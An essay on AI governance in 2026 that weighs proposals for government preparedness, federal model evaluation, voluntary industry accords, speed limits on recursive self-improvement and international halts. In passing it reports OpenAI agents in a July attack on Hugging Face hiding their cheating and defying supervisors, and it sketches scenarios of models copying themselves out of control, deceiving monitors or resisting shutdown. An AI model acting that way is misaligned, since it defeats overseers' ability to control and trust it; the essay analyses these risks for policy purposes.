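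Sharing discoveries with defenders is also riskier in biology. A software flaw is useless to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous even after a vaccine exists, because many people won't have been vaccinated. A biological version of Project Glasswing could give vaccine makers and public health laboratories a powerful model, but it would have to control what they learned from the model much more tightly.

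The post-quantum standards are therefore the best precedent for biology. Engineers had them ready before anyone knew about the weaknesses, and they worked against an attack that nobody had planned for. Air filters and good masks are similar because they work against airborne viruses that scientists have never seen. If governments installed the filters and stockpiled the masks in advance, a restriction of a few months might be long enough to hand out the masks and start work on a vaccine. Without those preparations, the restriction would have to last for years, and companies haven't yet held back a model for nearly that long.

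## What would it take for governments to be able to respond?

To respond well to a dangerous AI system, a government has to hear about it early, understand the evidence and have the legal power to act. In 2026 the US government learned about frontier models mostly because companies chose to show them, and it had few specialists to test them. When it wanted to hold back Anthropic's models that summer, it used export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes.

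People who disagree about regulation often agree that governments should be better prepared, but they find it harder to agree on how much power to give governments and who decides when to use it.

### Prepare now, regulate later

In *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI argue that governments should avoid restrictive AI rules for now and build up their ability to regulate competently later. They make four assumptions:

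1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
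4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

If nobody knows what the technology will look like, detailed rules written today will probably not suit it. But if oversight is coming anyway, a government that waits to prepare will regulate hastily and badly. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build institutional capacity now and postpone restrictions, which keeps their options open.

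The plan is "radical" because of how much money and political effort its proponents would put into it. Given what is at stake, they think almost any amount is justified, even for a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. The only downside they would worry about is harm to innovation.

Winter and Bullock think the plan suits people with very different expectations. Those who expect the government to take over AI development in a crisis should want competent officials in charge of it, while those who dread such a takeover should want officials to have milder options.

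### What they would build

Governments would first need information from AI companies. Transparency duties require companies to publish facts about their models, while reporting duties require them to give more sensitive facts to an agency in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers to report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

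Whistleblowers are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing those risks. Other laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but releasing a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan Senate bill that would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law.

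They also want governments to:

- assure competing companies that antitrust law lets them share safety information, and set up secure channels between agencies and allied countries
- give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, a permanent legal basis and more money
- write detailed security standards for model weights, and perhaps make them a condition of federal contracts
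- recruit more experts, including a reserve corps from industry that officials could call on in an emergency

Security belongs on the list because a government can't usefully delay a model's release if a foreign power has already stolen the model. Winter and Bullock would also let agencies update legal definitions and would have Congress override state AI laws only once it knows what should replace them.

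### Is the cost to innovation negligible?

Reporting duties and whistleblower protection probably place little burden on AI companies. Strong security places more, because researchers work more slowly when they can't move code and data freely. Winter and Bullock avoid some of this slowdown by making the security standards voluntary, but a company that sells to the government would have less choice about following them.

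Testing before release can also take time. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June asking for one month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. This needn't delay a release if the company is still running its own tests. But if Chinese models are about 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest, a one-month delay would use up a third of the American lead, and a 90-day delay under the earlier draft could have used up all of it.

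Some of these drawbacks may be well worth accepting, but a government that accepts them is making the trade-off between safety and innovation that radical optionality was supposed to avoid.

The argument about spending has a similar problem. If a 5% chance of helping justifies spending almost any sum, it should also justify a small loss of innovation. Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian countries, that powerful AI might itself prevent a catastrophe, and that new technologies have usually benefited society. These are good reasons to doubt a broad ban, but they don't show that delaying one model by a month would do more harm than good.

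### Would new powers invite their own use?

A libertarian might object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise officials will never abuse new powers. He thinks companies would still benefit, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will want a government that can regulate narrowly and competently.

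Winter and Bullock add that most of their measures give governments information, not control over companies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers. To illustrate the danger of such powers, they cite a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They acknowledge, though, that one might want officials to be able to do much the same things in a real emergency.

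Their main protection against abuse is oversight by elected politicians, including the White House. This is weak protection, because in their own example the abuse seemed to come from an elected administration. Courts, narrow statutes and published reasons for decisions would be better.

But the events of 2026 also weaken the libertarian objection. The government held back several models without having built most of what Winter and Bullock recommend. Officials who know little about AI can still act forcefully, and they are more likely than well-informed ones to pick the wrong target.

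### Who decides when to act?

Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". For the most serious risks, that may never become clear. The evidence on biological weapons and loss of control has been ambiguous so far, and Bullock concedes that people won't all agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to need regulation.

A government that recognises a danger may still lack the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this figure to argue against overriding state laws too early, but it also counts against their own plan. Without emergency powers, an agency that knew exactly which model was dangerous could still have to wait for Congress or stretch an old law to cover it.

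The obvious solution is for governments to decide part of their response in advance. Winter and Bullock include if-then rules among their flexible tools, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that public bodies set triggers for independent review or suspension, then revisit their arrangements every three or six months. A legislature could, for example, let an agency delay a model's release for 60 days if the agency's testers and an outside evaluator both found that the model could carry out a specified kind of attack. A longer delay would need a court's approval.

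This would limit abuse and settle who decides. It would also be a precommitment rule, with the usual risk of specifying the wrong attack. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore seems to need at least a few commitments, since without them it may not be able to use those options lawfully.

### Can governments hire and keep the people?

Winter and Bullock say that Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much money as CAISI. Published budgets broadly support this. The British institute has had about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026. Britain has a much smaller economy and far fewer frontier developers than the United States.

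Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, estimates that a House bill drafted by Obernolte and Trahan implies a larger budget for CAISI, of about $100 million a year. She expects the main costs to be specialists and classified computing facilities, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Even with that budget, CAISI would struggle to match industry pay. Bullock notes that Meta has offered top researchers pay packages worth $1 billion or more, so a single offer could equal ten years of CAISI's larger budget.

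Faster hiring procedures would reduce delays but wouldn't raise pay. Under both Conservative and Labour governments, Britain has made recruiting from frontier labs a performance target for its institute. Khan points out that a credible evaluator has to hire from the labs, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Some of these hires will later return to the companies they tested, so the evaluator needs conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods.

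Governments can also lose capacity much faster than they build it. In early 2025 the first director of CAISI's predecessor left, and the Trump administration cut staff at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A statute like the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has a section on CAISI, could make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't stop an administration from leaving jobs unfilled.

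Keeping regulators independent is another difficulty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A commenter on Bullock's article argued that this makes it hard to build an expert, politically balanced staff. The ruling changes little for CAISI, which, like Britain's institute, has always been part of a cabinet department. But it makes it harder for Congress to create an AI regulator that a president can't control.

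### Planning the response together

Even a well-staffed agency would have to work with companies, hospitals and cloud providers in an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that company policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about what everyone should do if prevention fails.

Some of his examples fall between the categories that companies use. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, leaving people unsure how dangerous it is. Companies have no shared plan for such cases, so the people involved would have important conversations for the first time during the crisis.

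Other fields are better prepared for emergencies than AI is. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must promptly report outbreaks that could become international emergencies. Nuclear regulators use a common scale for accidents, so they don't have to settle on terms during an emergency.

Mengesha proposes that organisations exchange their plans beforehand through what he calls a Scenario Response Registry. It would work in four steps:

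1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as the escape of a model that can hack.
2. AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. The participants practise, then revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

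The July attack on Hugging Face shows why drills could help. A drill might have revealed months earlier that the models' safety filters would hinder defenders, and the developers could have arranged special access for those defenders. OpenAI might also have agreed with other companies on a way to warn them that an intrusion could be coming from its own tests.

Filing a plan is a form of precommitment. Mengesha would strengthen it by giving organisations with good plans easier access to public computing power or government contracts. Organisations could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This combines the two approaches well, because participants commit to a first response but keep revising their plans.

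Mengesha thinks that transparency alone, without legal commitments, may be enough to improve coordination substantially. That seems plausible for sharing contact details or technical data, where everyone gains from cooperating. It is less likely when the planned response is expensive, such as shutting down a popular model. He also warns that organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that industry or officials may influence which scenarios the panel chooses.

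He also cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to prevent a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know exactly where the danger point was. Companies could learn from a registry how others planned to respond, but not how close they were to a catastrophe.

### Private regulators and resident evaluators

If governments can't hire enough experts, they could license private organisations to do some of the work. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the outcomes it wanted and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did its job badly. Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which a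 company that submitted to a private regulator would get some protection from lawsuits.

Competition among private regulators could also lower standards, since an AI company may prefer the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies earned fees from the firms whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. To prevent a similar failure, the government would have to recognise a lax regulator before a disaster exposed it. As Winter and Bullock argue, private regulation therefore still requires a highly competent public office. A private body also can't force a reckless company to join.

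Khan questions whether the US needs private assessors for frontier developers. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government testers could start sooner and wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they examined. She accepts that a mix of government and private testers may make sense if the number of models grows.

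Evaluators embedded in the companies, as Amodei has proposed, would see more than an auditor who visits once a year. They could watch internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack began. But Karpf and Gyges have good reason to worry about the evaluators' pay and power if a company lets them in voluntarily.

US nuclear regulation deals with both worries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant and limits how long each can stay at one site. Plant owners fund the commission through compulsory fees, but they don't choose or employ their inspectors. The owners must let the inspectors in, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down.

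Inspectors at AI companies would need similar legal backing. Their job would also be harder, because nuclear inspectors check a plant against detailed requirements, and nobody has yet written equally good requirements for loss of control over AI.

### What is voluntary and what is enforceable

The US government's main agreement with the AI industry is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give internal staff the authority to do this properly, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises.

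The Accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form a safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post.

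These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who hadn't yet examined anything, then write its own minimum standards in January.

The government's reviews of new models are also voluntary, and outsiders know little about them. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, as Trump's June order required. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the document. A group of policy advocates asked Trump to release it in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a developer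 could train a model to pass them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing who reviews the models or what happens after a bad result.

| Arrangement | What happens if a company doesn't comply |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | No announced penalty |
| Federal review before release | Nothing, since companies can decline |
| Testing by Britain's institute | Nothing, since access depends on the company's agreement |
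| California's SB 53 | The state can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can impose large fines and restrict a model in the EU |
| US export controls | Criminal and civil penalties |

Some voluntary promises could become enforceable. If a company wrote its Accord controls into the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, California could penalise it for ignoring them. The penalty would be tiny for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it broke the law might hurt more. Courts can also act without new AI rules. Duball describes a class action accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law in the Hugging Face incident. A lawsuit can compensate victims and make companies more careful, but it usually takes years.

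Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. Voluntary testing has given the institutes practice and working relationships with companies, both of which they would need if testing became compulsory. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three more companies agreed to let CAISI examine early versions of their models.

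### OpenAI's plan for a federal evaluator

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making some of this compulsory. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough expertise and staff. Companies would also have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors every year. In return, Congress would override state laws covering the same frontier risks.

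Under this plan, CAISI would recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan thinks this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice, and that publicity and later lawsuits are poor protection against an irreversible catastrophe. Amodei's rival proposal would let the government block the release.

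OpenAI is reasonably concerned about giving one agency, especially a slow one, the power to hold up every product. But OpenAI's proposed rule would make the check weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose five companies submit models in the same month and CAISI can finish only three evaluations in time. The other two are released untested, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to submit when the queue is long. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

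The plan also depends on measures of recursive self-improvement that don't exist yet. CAISI would develop them with the companies it evaluates, using data those companies supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. She would let companies contribute but have CAISI publish its methods, get them checked independently and make the final decisions. Even terms that sound simple can take years to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

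The most serious problem is timing. Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to hire staff and develop tests. If Congress canceled state laws in the same bill that set up the federal system, SB 53 could end long before that system worked. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could complete evaluations on time.

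## Why might adaptation come too late?

Adaptation would come too late if AI did irreversible harm while governments were still hiring experts and hospitals were still repairing their software. Much of the safety-focused camp thinks this could happen, so its members want limits on AI before anyone can prove that the limits are necessary. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some failures of advanced AI would be permanent.
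2. People may get little or no warning before such a failure.
3. AI's capabilities may grow faster than institutions can respond.
4. Limits must therefore be in place before the danger is evident.

The claims about permanence, warning and speed are empirical. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the limits would work and wouldn't do more harm than they prevented.

### How strong is the evidence?

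In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity would probably survive AI-enabled cyberattacks, engineered diseases and even wars. But humanity might not survive superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Such systems could take power permanently and kill people, either to stop them building rival AI or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

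If AI took power permanently, people by definition couldn't recover. It is uncertain whether anyone will build AI capable of this and whether it would do so, and nobody can safely test this by experiment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are educated guesses. The evidence is firmer that developers can't reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, but it doesn't show that a more capable model would try to take over.

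The evidence is mixed on whether there will be enough warning to adapt. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The attack was a useful warning because it led to a training pause and new bills within two months. But if models hide their misconduct, the next warning could be harder to notice.

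Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only once models are too capable for people to recover from a failure. If they are right, surviving a dozen small incidents is little evidence that we would survive a large one. The argument depends heavily on this claim, which is very hard to check in advance.

The claim about speed has the most data behind it, though much of the data comes from one company. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Meanwhile, after four years, US officials still have not settled which cyber incidents companies must report. Even so, faster research may not bring equally fast change outside the laboratory. METR (2025), which ran a small pilot survey on the subject, noted that some people expect automated AI research to transform the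 economy, while others are sceptical.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes about AI risk in a personal capacity. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that developing advanced AI safely depends on three things:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
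- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Safety research, evaluations and restraint can each partly make up for weakness in the others. If safety research goes quickly, developers need less restraint, and if evaluations are good, they can save restraint for the steps that need it. But if making the next generation of models safe would take 18 months and competition allows only six, developers would be a year short. AI could shorten the 18 months by doing much of the safety research, though people would have to trust the AI that did it.

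Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this problem. If they admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but rule one out anyway, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the scenario where a slowdown is necessary.

He is most confident about "building the brakes", his term for gaining the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence shows that it's necessary. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines technical measures that would let governments carry out a coordinated halt. Someone who doubts that a halt will ever be necessary could still support preparing for one, as some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did.

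Carlsmith also disputes the common view that rivals will race whatever happens. In one of his examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, your country has a good reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning probably isn't worth that. Each country does best by matching the other, so a credible promise to go slowly can be enough to get the other to slow down too.

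The example works only if both governments believe in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a government that doesn't believe in it will race anyway, and may not even want an agreement. In September, President Trump and the Chinese government both dismissed the calls for a slowdown, so this may well be the real situation.

### How restraint can go wrong

Carlsmith gives more space to the problems with restraint than many critics of restraint do. One of his biggest doubts is about research into better training methods, which is much harder to detect than a data centre. He uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. The estimate's margin of error runs from five to 14 months, so catching up could take anywhere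 from about 17 months to almost four years.

A pause might slow this research by leaving researchers less computing power for experiments, or AI might speed the research up. Carlsmith thinks international limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years but doubts they could last for decades.

Approving new models would also be difficult. A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods without passing them to competitors. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak, perhaps directly to a secret project. Countries could avoid this by approving nothing, but Carlsmith thinks a plan with no way to approve safe models would be bad and unpopular.

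He worries most about concentration of power. A domestic regulator doesn't need to own any AI, just as aviation officials don't need to build aircraft, but worldwide restraint might lead to a single joint project or to one country enforcing the rules through military dominance. The surveillance needed to find every secret research team would be frightening in itself. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian governments that ignored the rules or used the delay to catch up.

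Delay also does harm, even if everything goes well, because people keep dying of ordinary causes and nuclear war or an engineered pandemic remains possible. Carlsmith estimates that another year's delay would have to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. The low end applies if we count only other threats to humanity's survival, and the high end applies if we count ordinary deaths. The high end is above the earlier estimate for Andreessen's claim because Carlsmith assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI would prevent all of those deaths.

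Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily pass this test, but the hundredth year might not. He therefore objects to keeping a ban until someone produces a formal proof of safety. He would rather have limits that apply at each new level of capability and end when developers meet the standard, much like a company safety policy that the company couldn't rewrite. He also rejects the view that safety-minded people should give up on alignment research and work only for a ban.

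### Is it 2027 or 2050?

Estimates of how much time remains for adaptation depend on forecasts that differ by more than twenty years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's view on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on an April and May poll of a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction).

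| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century |

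The difference in milestones doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts. One would expect AI to replace AI researchers before it outdoes professionals in every office job, because that is a narrower achievement. But Lifland and colleagues also think AI could beat top experts at virtually everything within about a year, which is at least as hard as the panel's milestone.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They calculate that AI's own contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. Most of their simple methods now predict that AI will replace human researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods agree partly because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error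 in that evidence could shift them all.

The group's forecasting record gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a legislature can't rewrite its plans every quarter.

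The panel has the opposite problem, because it answered before the summer's incidents and METR's November estimate. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. By late 2026, models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so at least the 2030 date looks too late. These software results are weaker evidence about AI's progress in law, medicine or management.

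If the 2027 forecast is right, most of what resilience advocates recommend won't be ready in time. A new agency that needs three years to hire staff and develop tests would come too late, as would an ordinary treaty and many of the planned switches to new cryptography. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. If the 2050 forecast is right, governments have time to build institutions and learn from smaller accidents, and a detailed ban written for the models of 2026 would probably be badly out of date by the time it was needed.

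A median forecast can be a poor guide to this choice. Someone could think there is a 20% chance of the milestone arriving in 2027 and still give 2047 as the median. A government that plans for 2047 then accepts a one-in-five chance of being unprepared, which is tolerable if the harm is job losses but not if it is permanent. The early part of the forecast should count for more than the median, at least in deciding how quickly to develop ways to slow or stop AI development.

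### An international halt

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that is among the strictest detailed plans for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US paused alone, so both countries must take part and the rules must apply everywhere.

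The draft would prohibit using more than 10^24 operations to train a model, and developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and California mainly requires companies to publish documents. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

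To enforce this, governments would track down existing AI chips and follow new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

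Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would give up useful AI, the US would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and there would be some risk of authoritarianism. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, and they point out that nuclear regulators guard against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

The chip limits seem more workable than the research ban. Chips are expensive and come from a few suppliers, but a handful of researchers can work out a better training method in an ordinary office. Carlsmith mentions the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective inspections. The Soviet Union violated it for years with a huge secret programme. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods could weaken their plan and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

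### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, makes a narrower objection to current policy. It criticised Amodei's plan for aircraft-style regulation because blocking a model's release would still let companies develop it. The July attack soon exposed this gap.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would cover development too. According to their short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. The US would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence. *The Growing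 Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar effort in Britain.

Bernie Sanders's bill tries to stop superintelligence before it exists by banning its precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor trait is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers.

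Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors themselves said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill's definition of superintelligence also includes systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes several models already on sale.

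The ban on precursor traits makes it a crime to possess today's most advanced systems. Supporters could reply that the pause is meant to stop those systems anyway, but the pause, unlike the ban, ends when the new agency is ready. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A similar drafting mistake made Nevada's first law on driverless cars cover ordinary new cars, but that law didn't carry the threat of 20 years in prison that this ban does.

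Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. It would still need to define that term, which the current bill uses once without a definition, according to Reason. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, so legislators would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow and how to measure it.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus is open to a temporary pause, even a long one, and told the Senate in 2023 that the US needs an AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by the US alone. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month Chinese delay suggests he is right about acting alone. If other countries never followed, the law would mostly change who built superintelligence.

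### Could layers of defence be enough?

Resilience advocates can accept that people could lose control of AI and treat it as another risk that calls for several defences. A developer can restrict what an agent may touch, monitor what it does and keep the ability to shut it down. Cloud companies can look for stolen accounts, and banks can protect their systems against any intruder, human or not. Hugging Face's staff contained the July intrusion before they knew who was responsible. An AI that escaped would need computers and probably money, so it would have to get past many of these defences.

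They also argue that speculative risks justify little coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view, demanding stronger justification for measures that act before harm appears. *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, a Washington Examiner piece attacking an earlier Sanders proposal about data centres, says AI's potential is no reason for a moratorium, especially while China continues to develop the technology.

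Safety-focused writers can answer that the defences might all fail together. An AI capable enough to deceive its monitors might also find the flaws in a bank's software and persuade an employee to restart the AI after a shutdown. If the monitors are themselves AI models with similar training, they may share its faults. Stopping July's models is good evidence that the defences work against models of that ability, but much weaker evidence that they would stop more capable ones.

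Critics who call the risk speculative cannot reasonably demand proof from experience that a permanent disaster is possible, because only the disaster itself could provide it. Carlsmith asks people who dismiss the risk what evidence would change their minds. An accelerationist who gave a specific answer, such as a model that repeatedly evades shutdown outside a test, would have written most of an if-then commitment. Supporters of a ban should likewise be able to say what evidence would persuade them to lift it.

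The reply supports some policies much better than others. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, governments that learned to track chips and coordinate a halt will have wasted some money. A law that imprisons people for possessing today's models would do far more damage, so its supporters need much stronger evidence than the possibility of a catastrophe.

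## What would limits on the pace of AI buy, and what would they cost?

The limits that AI companies proposed in late 2026 would probably gain a few months, and the stricter ones that some outside forecasters want might gain about a year. The US would risk losing part of its lead over China, but it could fall back on its advantage in computing power, which is much larger than its short lead in models suggests.

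Most of these proposals combine a fixed limit with room to adjust it. For example, a law might set a minimum wait before a company can use a new model in its own research, and let an agency lengthen the wait.

### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

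He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

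Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down. That step mostly helps outsiders confirm that a company claiming to be slowing down really is.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. This fills the gap in Amodei's June plan, which focused on releases.

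The speed limit is the most original part of Amodei's proposal. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. He wants to allow ordinary assistance, such as AI that writes code for filtering data, but prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.

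A waiting period gives evaluators time to study a model before it influences the next one, without anyone first having to prove that the model is dangerous. It resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, except that the agency, as Amodei describes it, could only lengthen the wait, so a company couldn't lobby it to go below the legal minimum.

The word "significantly" could leave a loophole, though, because a company might make ten small improvements to a model, none of them significant by itself, and never have to wait.

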